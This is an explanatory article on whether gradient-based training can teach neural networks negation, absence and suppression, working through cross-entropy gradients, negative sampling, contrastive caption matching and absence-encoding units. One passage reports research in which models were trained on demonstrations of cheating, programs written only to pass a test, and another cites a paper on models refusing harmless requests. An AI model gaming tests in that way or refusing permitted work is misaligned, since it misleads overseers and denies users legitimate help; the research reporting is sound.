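# Does gradient-based training teach neural networks only what to aim for? Negation, absence and suppression in learned models

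## What the claim says and what it assumes

A neural network is a computer program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Engineers set those numbers by training, which means feeding the program examples, measuring how far its output is from the output they wanted, and changing the numbers a little to shrink the gap. They usually choose the changes by gradient descent. Some people who write about artificial intelligence conclude that because training moves a network toward right answers, the network can learn what things are but never what they are not, and cannot represent "not X". This claim is a composite of informal arguments from magazine articles, an industry column and a few technical papers, and no single author has stated all of it.

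A network trained to label photographs as either cat or dog must divide its confidence between two outputs that add up to one. If it is shown a picture of an empty garden, it will still give some mix of cat and dog, because it has no output for "no cat here". This leaves open whether anything inside the network represents the absence of a cat.

Max Versace, whose company sold a remedy for the problem, gives a similar example in IEEE Spectrum's *How an overlooked feature of deep learning networks* (2019). A network trained only on pictures of apples and bananas must label an orange as one or the other. His complaint is about the list of possible outputs, which engineers can extend by adding a "neither" label and training pictures for it. The stronger claim about "not X" is that training cannot produce a representation of "no cat" anywhere in the network, whatever its outputs. In the cat-and-dog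 example, if every training picture shows exactly one animal, "no cat" and "dog" are true of the same pictures, so a unit that responds to dogs also detects the absence of cats. Distinguishing the two requires pictures with both animals or neither.

### How training works

A network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit has a number, its activation, which changes with every input. To compute an activation, the program multiplies the activations in the layer below by weights, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a fixed function that typically rises with it. Training adjusts the weights and biases. An active unit pushes the next unit's activation up if the weight between them is positive and down if it is negative. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units. Researchers call a hidden unit, or a direction in the activations of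 many hidden units, a feature when it tracks some property of the input, such as fur or a curved edge.

*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) gives the classic description of the training procedure. The network turns an input into an output, and the program compares that output with the target, the output that the example marks as right. Nothing changes unless the two differ, in which case the program works backward from the output layer to compute how a small change in each weight would affect the error, which is measured by the loss. It then takes one gradient step, moving all the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Only the output units have targets. A hidden unit's correction depends on how much it contributed to the errors in later layers, and nobody specifies what the unit should represent.

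A classifier such as the cat-and-dog network first gives every possible answer a raw score, or logit. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. The usual loss for such a network is cross-entropy, which *Softmax Is Not an Artificial Trick* (2019) writes out in terms of the logits. In two steps:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_m e^{z_m}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y$$

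Here $z_i$ is the logit of answer $i$, $p_i$ is its probability, and $y$ is the right answer. With a logit of 2 for cat and 0 for dog, softmax gives cat a probability of about 0.88 and dog about 0.12. If the photograph shows a cat, the loss is about 0.13. If it shows a dog, the loss is about 2.13, and the next gradient step will be larger. The loss formula refers explicitly only to the right answer, but the sum in the denominator also includes the logits of all the wrong answers.

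A language model is a classifier with a much longer list of answers. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Calvin University's course notes *376 Unit 1* describe this as a classification task like any other. The target is the token that came next in the document, and engineers call the method next-token prediction. Tokens throughout the training text serve as targets, including "not", "never" and the words that follow them.

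Developers usually follow this first round of training with others. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model with the same loss on questions or instructions paired with good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers and a scorer rates them. A low rating can produce a negative training signal, an update that makes a particular output less probable.

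### Four claims in one

The broad conclusion about "not X" runs together four claims:

1. The loss claim: training only ever pulls a network toward targets, and never pushes it away from anything.
2. The representation claim: no feature that a network learns can mean "not X".
3. The prompt claim: a model cannot act on the word "not" in a prompt.
4. The training-text claim: text that forbids or denies X teaches a model X.

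Careful technical writers have come close to the loss claim. Goldberg (2023) wrote that supervised learning "allows only positive feedback", since the model sees questions with their correct answers, whereas reinforcement learning can also tell the model that an answer is wrong. He argued from learning theory that this difference matters, because a negligent teacher who only demonstrates can leave out the examples that would expose a wrong hypothesis, while a learner who can propose answers and have them marked will find the mistake. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) observed in *ORPO* that cross-entropy gives "no direct penalty" to tokens other than the answer. *Complement Objective Training* (2019) makes the milder criticism that cross-entropy largely ignores the information in the incorrect classes.

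All of these remarks are about one kind of loss, and the loss claim is about training in general. Gradient descent lowers whatever number engineers give it, and they are free to choose a number that grows with the probability of a bad output. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both*, even report stable learning from negative feedback alone. So the loss claim can at most be a claim about training on right answers with cross-entropy. It is shaky there too. Hong and his co-authors wrote "direct", which leaves room for an indirect penalty by way of the softmax, and Goldberg himself remarked that supervised training "punishes" a model for small deviations from the prescribed text. (A neighbouring argument, that rewards last better than prohibitions, takes it for granted that networks can learn from prohibitions and disputes only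 how well the lesson holds.)

The representation claim and the prompt claim usually appear together. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbots Don’t Know What Stuff Isn’t*, from May 2023, tries to explain why chatbots stumbled over negated sentences. It says that models get meaning from weights that link words to the words they often appear with, such as "rose" to "flower" and "red", and that it is "impossible to learn" what "not" means in this way. The researchers the magazine interviewed were mostly less categorical. Nora Kassner, who had tested Google's early language model BERT, partly blamed the data. People mostly state what is the case, because doing so already rules out the alternatives, as giving a date of birth rules out every other date. Allyson Ettinger suspected that fixing the problem would require moving away from word prediction as the objective. Myeongjun Jang and Thomas Lukasiewicz had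 just found ChatGPT better at negation than its predecessors, which Jang credited to human feedback.

A columnist on SemiWiki, a semiconductor industry website, discussed the Quanta article and went further: "There is no place in such a model to handle negation of a word." The columnist reasoned that the terms in the training data are necessarily positive, "X" and never "not X". A database query can easily select all clients who are *not* in the US. Doing the same with language models, according to the columnist, would seem to require one model for "in the US" and another for "not in the US", and the number of models would grow exponentially with the number of terms that someone might want to negate.

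Both halves of this are doubtful. "Not" is common in written English, even if Kassner is right that negated sentences are rarer than affirmative ones. The multiplication of models follows only if a network cannot learn negation as one operation that applies to many terms. Rumelhart and colleagues gave a small counterexample in 1986. They trained a network on three ordinary input bits and one "negation bit". The network had to copy the ordinary bits to its output when the negation bit was off and output their opposites when it was on. Nothing in the input marked which bit was the negation bit. Gradient descent took fewer than 5,000 passes through the patterns to find weights that did both.

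The result depends on the wiring. cybertronai's *Negation*, a modern rerun, reached a solution from 27 of 30 random starting points with six hidden units and from none with three. The 1986 network succeeded with three, but it also had direct connections from input to output. A network this small proves little about chatbots, but it is enough to answer the argument from counting models.

Quanta's article and the SemiWiki column both treat Bard, Google's chatbot of 2023, as current, so they are good evidence of what people were claiming then but not of how the models of 2026 behave. Mann, Saxena and colleagues have since made a softer version of the claim in *Don't Think of the White Bear*. They accept that a model may act on an instruction such as "do not mention X", but say that suppressing a concept "requires internally activating it", which may bring X back.

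The training-text claim is the most recent of the four and came out of an experiment. In *Learning from Negative Examples*, Enkhbayar (2025) trained some models on insecure code with a warning attached and others on similar code without one. The models trained with warnings reproduced the flagged content 76.7% of the time and those trained without them 83.3%, a difference that was not statistically significant. This result is unsurprising at first sight, because in next-token prediction the tokens of bad code that follow a warning are targets like any others.

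### How one part can be false and another true

Getting from the loss claim to the representation claim requires assuming that the inside of a network can only mirror the labels on its outputs. The 1986 chapter has a counterexample to this as well. Rumelhart and his co-authors trained a network to switch its output on when exactly one of two inputs was on. The loss only compared outputs with targets. In one solution, the hidden unit turned on only when *neither* input was on, and it then turned the output off. Nobody had labelled anything "neither", and the unit took on that role because it helped the network match the targets.

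The loss claim can also be false of a network while the representation claim is true. Suppose an engineer forbids negative weights and trains the network with heavy penalties on wrong outputs. The loss claim is false because the penalties push the network away from those outputs. But the representation claim is true if every input unit signals that something is present. Without negative weights, more of X in the input can never lower an activation in a later layer, so no unit can be more active because X is missing.

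The prompt claim also does not follow from the representation claim. A model given the phrase "not a gas" could lower the logit of "gas" and leave the other logits alone. It would then have acted on the "not" without having a feature for "not gas" and without strengthening the alternatives, "solid" and "liquid".

Vision-language models, which match pictures with captions, show why the loss claim and the prompt claim must be judged separately. Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT told Zewe, who covered her group's work for MIT News, that captions are "a positive label" and that this is "the whole problem", since nobody captions a picture of a jumping dog "no helicopters". Her group found that such models largely disregard negation in a query. But the loss used to train CLIP, a widely used model of this type, does include a negative signal, because it lowers the match between a picture and the captions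 of other pictures. "No" had little effect despite that signal. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, then fine-tuned CLIP models on millions of captions that contain negations. Recall on negated queries rose by 10% and accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 28%. They had changed the data but not the model's design, so at least part of the problem lay in the captions.

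The training-text claim does not follow from the prompt claim, because a prompt steers a model whose weights are already fixed, while training text changes the weights. A model might obey every "do not" in its prompts and still have absorbed the content of a thousand warnings during training. Nor does it follow from the loss claim. Next-token prediction on a warning and the code after it raises the probability of the code *given the warning*, but what happens without the warning depends on how the network generalises. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic trained models on demonstrations of cheating, such as programs written only to pass a particular test, and put an explicit request for the cheating into every training prompt. Without the request, the models wrote correct solutions. Conversely, a model can learn content from a negative training signal. *LLMs sometimes generate purely negatively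 reinforced text* describes a training set-up in which certain passwords occurred only in examples that gave a small model an incentive not to output them, yet the model still guessed the passwords 13% more often than chance.

### Which evidence bears on which part

For any particular loss, we can determine whether a gradient step pushes wrong answers down by differentiating the loss with respect to each logit and checking the sign. But this calculation covers a single example, and all examples share the same weights. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model only on answers that people had preferred, the probability of the rejected answers also rose. Determining what training does to unwanted outputs in the long run therefore requires training experiments, especially ones that compare training with and without an added negative signal.

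The representation claim is universal ("no feature can"), so one valid construction refutes it. *What is Missing?* (2026) gives one. A unit with negative weights from the units that detect X, and a steady source of positive input, will be active when X is absent. The construction doesn't show whether ordinary training ever produces such units in large models. To find out, researchers have to look for candidates in trained networks and switch them off to see whether the output changes.

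Tests with negated prompts bear on the prompt claim, but their results go out of date with each generation of models. They also don't show why a model fails. A model that completes "A robin is not a" with "bird", as BERT did, may have no internal trace of the "not", or one too weak to outweigh the strong association between robins and birds. These cases call for different remedies, and only evidence from inside the model can distinguish them.

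Testing the training-text claim requires matched training runs on the same content, one with a warning attached and one without. It also requires a third model trained on neither version, to show how much of the behaviour was there before the training.

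## What one gradient step does to the wrong answers

To test the loss claim on cross-entropy, we can put the softmax formula in place of $p_y$ in the loss, $-\log p_y$, which splits it into two terms:

$$L = -z_y + \log \sum_m e^{z_m}$$

The first term contains only the logit of the right answer. Its derivative with respect to that logit is −1, so on its own it would make every gradient step raise the right answer and leave the others alone. The second term contains all the logits. Its derivative with respect to $z_k$ is $e^{z_k}$ divided by the sum of all the exponentials, which is $p_k$, the probability that the network currently gives to answer $k$. Adding the two derivatives gives

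$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - y_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 if answer $k$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes this as the difference between the probability that the model assigned and what actually happened.

Gradient descent moves each logit against its derivative. For a wrong answer the derivative is its probability, which is always above zero under softmax. So the step lowers the logit of every wrong answer, and lowers it more if the answer was more probable. For the right answer the derivative is $p_y - 1$, which is negative, so its logit rises.

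Suppose a network has three possible answers and sees a photograph of a dog. It gives "cat" a logit of 2, "dog" 1 and "rabbit" 0. A gradient step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, has this effect:

| | Cat | Dog (right) | Rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit before | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Probability before | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Derivative, $p_k - y_k$ | 0.665 | −0.755 | 0.090 |
| Logit after | 1.335 | 1.755 | −0.090 |
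| Probability after | 0.362 | 0.551 | 0.087 |

The step pushes both wrong answers down, "cat" about seven times as hard as "rabbit". The three derivatives add up to zero, so the upward push on "dog" equals the two downward pushes combined. Cho points out in *Softmax forever, or why I like softmax* that the signal shrinks as the network approaches the right answer. Once "dog" has a probability of 0.99, a step of size 1 raises its logit by only 0.01 and lowers the other two by a total of 0.01.

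A different calculation makes the loss claim look true. *Taming the Cross Entropy Loss* (2018) differentiates the same loss with respect to the logarithm of each probability and gets −1 for the right answer and exactly 0 for every wrong one. Both calculations are correct, but a network outputs logits, which softmax turns into probabilities that must sum to one, so the network can't adjust one log-probability alone. The $p_k$ in the formula above is the indirect penalty that Hong and colleagues' wording left room for.

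Losses without a logarithm also penalize wrong answers. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) derives the gradient for a family of losses $f(p_y)$ that depend only on the probability of the right answer, $p_y$, and never increase as it grows. The derivative with respect to the logit of a wrong answer $k$ is $-f'(p_y)\,p_y\,p_k$, which cannot be negative. If the loss falls as $p_y$ rises, it therefore pushes down the logits of all the wrong answers, although its formula refers only to the right one.

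### From one example to many

In next-token prediction, "wrong" only means that a token did not come next in this document. *A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) gives the example of "the cat ate the", which could continue with either "mouse" or "bird". If the document has "mouse", the step lowers the score of "bird", and another document may raise it again. Averaged over many documents, the derivative for each word's score is the model's probability for that word minus the frequency with which it follows the phrase. If "mouse" follows 70% of the time and "bird" 30%, the average derivative is zero when the model gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.

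If a word never follows the phrase in the training text, training only pushes down the word's score in that position. Ordinary text therefore carries information about what doesn't happen, even if nobody writes it down. The SemiWiki columnist's premise that the terms in training data are always positive may be true of the sentences but wrong about the training signal.

All of this treats the logits as numbers that training can move freely, whereas a real gradient step moves weights, and every logit depends on many of the same weights. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on language models that refuse harmless requests, uses a formula that separates these effects. For a small step on a training example $x$ with answer $y$, the change in the log-probabilities on some other input $x'$ is approximately

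$$\Delta \log p(x') \approx -\eta \, A(x') \, K(x', x) \, G(x, y)$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. $G$ is the list of derivatives $p_k - y_k$ on the training example. The matrix $K$ measures how far a change of weights that moves one logit on $x$ also moves each logit on $x'$. $A$ converts changes in logits into changes in log-probabilities. The table above corresponds to a network in which $K$ leaves every logit independent of the others.

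Because the network's weights are shared, a logit can move in the opposite direction from the one in which the loss pushes it. Suppose the network computes the "dog" and "rabbit" logits from much the same features, such as fur and four legs, so that moving one moves the other 0.9 times as far. In the dog photograph, the direct push on "rabbit" is −0.090, but the upward push on "dog" adds 0.9 × 0.755, or about 0.680, so the "rabbit" logit rises by 0.590. This effect could help explain why Hong and colleagues found that fine-tuning on preferred answers also made rejected answers more probable, since the two kinds of answer have much in common.

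### Outputs with a target of zero

Under softmax, a training step can lower a wrong answer only while raising a right one. Engineers can avoid this by giving each label its own yes/no output. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ turns that output's logit into the probability of "yes", and the target is 1 if the labeled object is in the picture and 0 if it isn't. For a photograph of an empty garden, the targets for "cat" and "dog" are both 0.

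The loss for a target of 0 is $-\log(1 - \sigma(z))$, and its derivative is $\sigma(z) - 0$, the predicted probability minus the target. This is always positive, so each picture without a cat pushes the "cat" logit down, and no other logit needs to rise. If the "cat" logit for the empty garden is 2, the predicted probability of a cat is 0.88. One step of size 1 lowers the logit to 1.12 and the probability to 0.75. The empty garden is a negative example, and it contradicts the loss claim without relying on a softmax.

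Squared error, the loss Rumelhart and colleagues used in 1986, behaves more like the claim. It is half the sum of the squared differences between outputs and targets, and for an output that can take any value, its derivative is the output minus the target. If we treat the numbers 2, 1 and 0 from the dog photograph as outputs, with targets of 0, 1 and 0, the derivatives are 2, 0 and 0. A step of size 1 lowers "cat" to 0 and leaves "dog" and "rabbit" unchanged, because they are already at their targets. If "rabbit" had been at −1, the step would have raised it to 0.

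Squared error pulls each output toward a target number, which for a wrong answer can be above or below the current output. Fleuret, in *Cross-entropy loss*, shows why this is awkward for classification. If the first of three answers, "cat", is right, the outputs (2, −1, −1) rank it first and the outputs (0, 1, 1) rank it last, but both have a mean squared error of 1. Even here, the loss claim fails for the most important output, because the step lowers the "cat" output from 2.

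Rumelhart and colleagues mostly used output units that pass their input through $\sigma$, which weakens the push when the network is most badly wrong. The error signal for such a unit is the difference between target and output, multiplied by the slope of $\sigma$, which is the output times one minus the output. If the target is 0 and the output is 0.99, the signal has a size of about 0.01, compared with 0.99 under cross-entropy. Course notes from the University of Edinburgh make the related point that maximum likelihood, the principle behind cross-entropy, penalises confident wrong values much more heavily than least squares does. The 1986 networks also typically had targets of 0.1 and 0.9, because such a unit can only reach 0 or 1 with infinitely large weights. An "off" unit that had fallen to 0.05 would therefore get a small push upward.

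### Losses that depend on wrong answers

Suppose we delete the second term of the cross-entropy formula and keep only $-z_y$, which rewards raising the right answer's logit but doesn't penalize raising the others. The network could then lower the loss forever by raising all its logits on every picture, without learning to tell a cat from a dog.

LeCun and colleagues analysed this problem in terms of energy, a score (the logit with its sign reversed) that is low when an input and an answer fit together. They showed that if a loss only lowers the energy of right answers, training can produce a "collapsed solution", in which every answer fits every input equally well. Cross-entropy avoids the collapse because it also raises the energy of every answer in proportion to the answer's probability.

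On its page *Energy-Based Models*, LeCun's laboratory at New York University (CBLL) demonstrated the collapse by training a pair of networks to learn $y = x^2$. One network receives $x$, the other receives $y$, and the energy is the distance between their outputs. When the researchers trained the pair only to lower the energy of correct combinations, both networks ended up producing the same constant output. When the loss also raised the energy of the lowest-energy wrong answer at least 0.3 away from the right one, the networks learned the curve. Cross-entropy also worked, but took more computation.

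Ordinary regression with squared error doesn't collapse, even though its loss refers only to the right value. The energy is the distance between the network's single output and $y$, so moving the output toward the right $y$ also moves it away from distant ones and raises their energy. In the more flexible design with two networks, the architecture doesn't guarantee this, so the loss has to raise the energy of wrong values.

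When a task has very many possible answers, calculating a push for every one takes a lot of computation, so researchers have looked for substitutes that take less. A historical example is word2vec, a Google method that represents each word as a list of numbers, or vector. In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013) wanted vectors that predict which words occur near each other. The full softmax was impractical because the computation needed for each step grows with the vocabulary, which can contain 100,000 to 10 million words.

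Their solution, negative sampling, turns the task into a series of yes/no questions. For a word $w$ and a word $c$ that really occurs near it, training maximises

$$\log \sigma(v'_c \cdot v_w) + \sum_{i=1}^{k} \log \sigma(-v'_{n_i} \cdot v_w)$$

where $v_w$ is the vector of $w$, and $v'_c$ and $v'_{n_i}$ are the vectors of the words that training pairs it with. The product of two vectors plays the part of a logit. The first term raises it for the real neighbour, and the sum lowers it for $k$ "noise" words, $n_1$ to $n_k$, which the program draws at random. Each noise word is a yes/no example with a target of 0. Mikolov and colleagues recommended 5 to 20 noise words for small datasets and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones. In one test on analogies, such as finding the capital that is to France as Berlin is to Germany, vectors trained with 5 noise words scored 59% and vectors trained with 15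 scored 61%.

The program draws noise words according to their frequency raised to the power 3/4, so a word that is 16 times as common as another is drawn 8 times as often. The choice doesn't depend on meaning, and nobody checks whether the noise words are unsuitable neighbours for $w$, so some may be good ones by chance.

Models that match pictures with captions use wrong pairings on a much larger scale. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained CLIP on 400 million pictures with captions. One part of the model turns each picture into a vector, and another does the same for each caption. Training compares every picture with every caption in a batch of $N$ pairs, then raises the similarity of the $N$ real pairs and lowers that of the $N^2 - N$ wrong ones. For each picture, the captions in the batch are the possible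 answers to a softmax, and for each caption, the pictures are. The derivative is again $p_k - y_k$, so the wrong captions most similar to a picture are pushed away hardest. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each step involves over a billion wrong pairings. *Captured by Captions* (2025) argues that the quality of the match depends on this push as well as on the pull toward the right caption.

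A later loss, introduced in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training* (Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023), gives the incorrect pairs their own labels. It treats every combination of picture and caption as a separate yes/no question, with a label of 1 for real pairs and −1 for all others. A batch of about 16,000 pairs contains 268 million negative examples. To stop these from overwhelming the first steps, the researchers added an adjustable constant to every logit and started it at −10. This makes the initial probability of a match about 1 in 22,000, close to the true proportion of about 1 in 16,000. Their SigLIP models are still in use, and *BiCLIP* (2026) proposes a way of adapting them to specialised kinds of image.

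Because this loss is a sum over pairs, Zhai and colleagues could test the effect of removing negative examples. They kept the image model fixed, trained the text model, and cut the number of negatives per real pair from about 16,000 to as few as 1.6. Removing negatives at random made the model worse at classifying images. Keeping only the hardest, meaning the mismatched pairs with the highest loss, almost preserved its performance. Keeping only the easiest did "not work at all". The derivative $\sigma(z)$ suggests that this is because easy negatives, whose probability is already close to zero, produce almost no push. A model trained only on them has little except the pull toward real pairs.

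### What survives of the loss claim

Cross-entropy pushes down wrong answers as a by-product of specifying a right one, so an engineer who knows only that a photograph doesn't show a cat has no target to enter in the formula. Lowering a named output without giving a right answer requires a different loss, and *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) finds that such updates have counterintuitive side effects. Goldberg's complaint about demonstrations also holds in a weaker form. Training on correct answers does push a network away from the alternatives, but the correct answers don't show which alternatives would be harmful or absurd and which would be nearly as good.

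The formula pushes down each wrong answer in proportion to its probability. In the dog photograph, "cat" gets the hardest push because the network gave it the most probability, and the push would be the same if "cat" were a synonym for "dog". Engineers who want to penalise errors by their seriousness have to add that information. *From Evaluation to Optimisation* (2026) does this for models that identify types of security weakness in Python code. It adds a second loss that penalises each wrong type according to its position relative to the right one in a hierarchy of weaknesses.

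Caption matching has the same limitation. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the aim of caption matching as bringing pictures with similar descriptions close together. But if a batch contains two photographs of dogs, training pushes each one away from the other's caption, even if both captions fit both photographs. This training assumes that a picture is unrelated to the captions of other pictures, an assumption that Zhai and colleagues acknowledge is "noisy and imperfect".

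Under softmax, a fall in one logit matters only relative to changes in the others, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged. As NYU's CBLL notes about this loss, "only relative values matter". In the dog example, the step changed the three logits by −0.665, +0.755 and −0.090. Adding 0.665 to each change gives 0, +1.420 and +0.575. No logit falls any more, but the resulting probabilities are identical.

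A falling logit doesn't guarantee a falling probability. In the dog example, with a step of 0.1 instead of 1, the logit for "rabbit" falls slightly, but its probability rises from 0.0900 to 0.0915. This happens because the logit for "cat" falls by more, and some of the probability lost by "cat" goes to "rabbit". If the logits can move freely, a step always widens the gap between the right answer's logit and each wrong one's. In the original example, with a step of 1, the gap between "dog" and "cat" changes by 1.420 in favor of "dog", and the gap between "dog" and "rabbit" by 0.845. Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so suppression is always relative to the other answers, unlike in a separate yes/no output, where the probability depends on that output's logit alone.

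A defender of the loss claim can still reply that every push away from X is really a pull toward everything else, and the mathematics supports this. Suppose we train the network only to make "cat" less probable, using the loss $-\log(1 - p_{\text{cat}})$. The derivatives for the "cat", "dog" and "rabbit" logits are 0.665, −0.486 and −0.179. The cross-entropy formula $p_k - y_k$ also works for targets that spread their probability over several answers, and it gives exactly the same derivatives for a target of 0 for "cat", 0.731 for "dog" and 0.269 for "rabbit". These target values are the network's own probabilities with "cat" removed and the rest scaled up to add to one. A push away from "cat" is therefore the same gradient step as a pull toward the other answers in their present proportions. A yes/no output with a target of 0 can likewise count as a pull toward the answer "no".

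But this reply makes the claim too weak to be interesting. If "toward a target" means toward the answer that the example marks as right, with no effect on the others, then the loss claim is false of cross-entropy, of yes/no outputs and of contrastive losses. If the target can be "anything except cat", the claim is true of every step that lowers the probability of "cat", and it no longer rules anything out. A pull toward "dog" can equally be described as a push away from everything that isn't "dog". And if "not cat" counts as a target, the claim gives no reason to think that a network trained on that target can't represent "not cat".

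## How a network can represent that something is absent

The loss determines which way training moves the weights. Whether any setting of the weights can give a network a feature that means "not X" is a separate question, and people who discuss it often confuse three different things. Suppose a language model has a feature that is active when a text describes something hot. For a text about iced tea, that feature is silent. The model might also have a "not hot" feature, which is active because heat is missing, and a "cold" feature, which is active because the tea is cold. Other texts separate the three:

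| Text about | "Hot" feature | "Not hot" feature | "Cold" feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boiling soup | active | silent | silent |
| Lukewarm soup | silent | active | silent |
| Iced tea | silent | active | active |
| Tax law | silent | depends on its wiring | silent |

According to the representation claim, a network cannot have a "not hot" feature. Such a feature would differ from an inactive "hot" feature, which adds nothing to the next layer because any weight times zero is zero, and which is inactive for both lukewarm soup and tax law. It would also differ from a "cold" feature, which represents the presence of a different property and is inactive for lukewarm soup. Many concepts, such as "cat" or "helicopter", have no opposite.

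### A negative weight and a source of drive

The construction in *What is Missing?* combines a negative weight from the feature for X with a source of positive input, or drive. The simplest source is the unit's own bias. Many networks pass a unit's total input through ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. Let $x$ be 1 when the feature for X is active and 0 when it is silent, and give a new unit a weight of −2 from that feature and a bias of 1:

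$$h = \text{ReLU}(1 - 2x)$$

If X is missing, $x = 0$ and $h = \text{ReLU}(1 - 2x) = 1$. If X is present, $x = 1$ and $h = \text{ReLU}(-1) = 0$. Without the bias of 1, the unit could not distinguish the two cases, because $\text{ReLU}(-2x)$ is 0 in both. Weak evidence of X lowers the activation partly, so $h$ is 0.5 when $x$ is 0.25.

This unit is active for every input without X, including the text about tax law. It becomes more selective if another feature, $c$, supplies the drive in place of the bias:

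$$h = \text{ReLU}(c - 2x)$$

Now $h$ is 1 when $c$ is 1 and $x$ is 0, and 0 in the other three cases, so the unit detects "c and not x". If $c$ stands for "food or drink" and $x$ for "hot", the unit is active for lukewarm soup and iced tea but inactive for tax law.

Fruit flies have neurons that work in a similar way. Rightward motion excites them and leftward motion inhibits them. An approaching predator produces motion in several directions at once, so the fly can distinguish it from something passing to the right.

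Robin Hesse and the other researchers behind *What is Missing?* define an encoded absence by what happens to a neuron when a concept enters the input. In slightly simplified notation, neuron $j$ encodes the absence of X in the setting $s$ if

$$z_j(s, X = 1) < z_j(s, X = 0)$$

where $z_j$ is the neuron's activation and $s$ is everything else in the input. The definition compares the same input with and without X, which resolves the ambiguity in the cat-and-dog network, where "dog" and "no cat" were true of the same pictures. If we add a cat to a picture of a dog and a unit's activation falls, the unit encodes the absence of cats. If the activation stays the same, the unit only detects dogs.

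The comparison works best on a unit's total input, before the ReLU. The ReLU outputs 0 for totals of both −2 and 0, so its output is the same for a unit that X has inhibited as for one that has received no input.

The definition sets no minimum size for the drop, so a neuron whose activation falls from 3.0 to 2.9 qualifies. Under it, any family of input patterns with a common effect is also a concept, even one without a name. Since units in large networks typically have many negative weights, most probably encode the absence of something to a slight degree. A small drop is therefore poor evidence that a network relies on an absence.

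Hesse and his co-authors describe several other ways a network can represent an absence. For instance, the drive can come from an average over the whole previous layer. Drive from other features could fail on inputs where few features are active, whereas a bias is the same for every input. A network also doesn't need a negative weight from X if it normalises a layer, rescaling the activations relative to one another. Suppose three units each have an activation of 1 and the network divides each by their total, giving 1/3 each. If X raises two of them to 2 and has no connection to the third, the third falls to 1/5.

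Some networks use functions that can output negative numbers, such as tanh, which ranges from −1 to 1. A unit can then signal the presence of X with a positive activation and its absence with a negative one, without needing a constant positive input. Training could just as easily produce the reverse, so researchers can't tell from the sign alone whether the unit is signaling presence or absence.

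*What is Missing?* extends the definition to features that are directions across many units. The activation along a direction $v$ is the inner product $\langle v, z \rangle$, where $z$ is the list of the layer's activations. The direction encodes the absence of X if adding X lowers this number. But if X raises the activation along $v$, it lowers the activation along $-v$ by the same amount, so every direction that encodes the presence of X has an opposite that encodes its absence. Under this definition, the representation claim is false of any network that represents X by a direction. Only experiments can show whether later layers use the opposite direction.

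### Networks without negative weights

Wang, Powell and colleagues (*Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, 2022) proved how much less a network can represent if none of its weights are negative. Their proof allows biases of either sign and any activation function that never decreases as its input grows, such as ReLU, $\sigma$ or tanh.

The proof uses the fact that such a network is monotone, meaning that raising some inputs and lowering none cannot lower any output. Because the weights are non-negative, raising an input cannot lower a unit's total. The bias is constant and the activation function preserves order, so the unit's output cannot fall either. This is true of every layer, and therefore of any stack of layers.

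A monotone network can't compute "not", because its output would have to fall from 1 to 0 as its input rose from 0 to 1. Wang and colleagues used the example of exclusive-or (XOR), where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is on and 0 otherwise. The output must rise from 0 to 1 when the inputs change from (0, 0) to (1, 0), then fall back to 0 when they change to (1, 1). A monotone network can't produce that fall, so however large it is, its output must be wrong by at least 0.5 for at least one of these input pairs.

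Monotone networks also can't separate a class from the rest of the input space if it occupies a closed region. For example, a monotone network given a room's temperature and humidity could not learn to recognise a comfortable room, because too much of either should switch the output off.

A network can compute XOR with only one negative weight. Suppose one hidden unit computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b)$ and a second computes $\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$, which is active only when both inputs are on. If the output unit gives the first a weight of 1 and the second a weight of −2, the output is 0 when both inputs are off, 1 when only one is on, and 2 − 2 = 0 when both are on.

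The theorem assumes that each unit applies its function to its own total, so it doesn't cover a softmax, which divides by a sum over all the answers. Suppose a network without negative weights gives the answer "yes" a logit of $a + b$ and the answer "no" a logit of $0.5 + 2\,\text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$. The "yes" logit is higher only when exactly one input is on, so the network solves XOR. Both logits are monotone, but the probability of "yes" depends on their difference, and the subtraction has the same effect as a negative weight.

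This theorem is the strongest support for the representation claim, but it doesn't apply to most networks, because engineers usually start training with small random weights of both signs and let gradient descent change them freely.

### What training finds

Gradient descent may not find every construction that works on paper, but it can learn negation. In the negation problem of Rumelhart and colleagues, a network learned to flip three input bits whenever a fourth bit was on. Their 1986 chapter also describes how the trained network did it.

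Flipping a bit on command is an XOR of that bit and the negation bit. Training split the task into three XORs, each with one hidden unit, and set the unneeded weights to zero. One hidden unit detected when the negation bit and its ordinary bit were both on. The other two encoded absence, because each detected when the negation bit and its own ordinary bit were both off.

The chapter's solution to a single XOR shows how a "neither" unit helps. The hidden unit and the output unit both have positive biases, so they are on unless something turns them off. With ReLU and round numbers in place of the learned weights, a network of this kind would be

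$$h = \text{ReLU}(1 - n - b), \qquad \text{output} = \text{ReLU}(2 - n - b - 2h)$$

where $n$ is the negation bit and $b$ the ordinary bit.

| $n$ | $b$ | $h$ ("neither") | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

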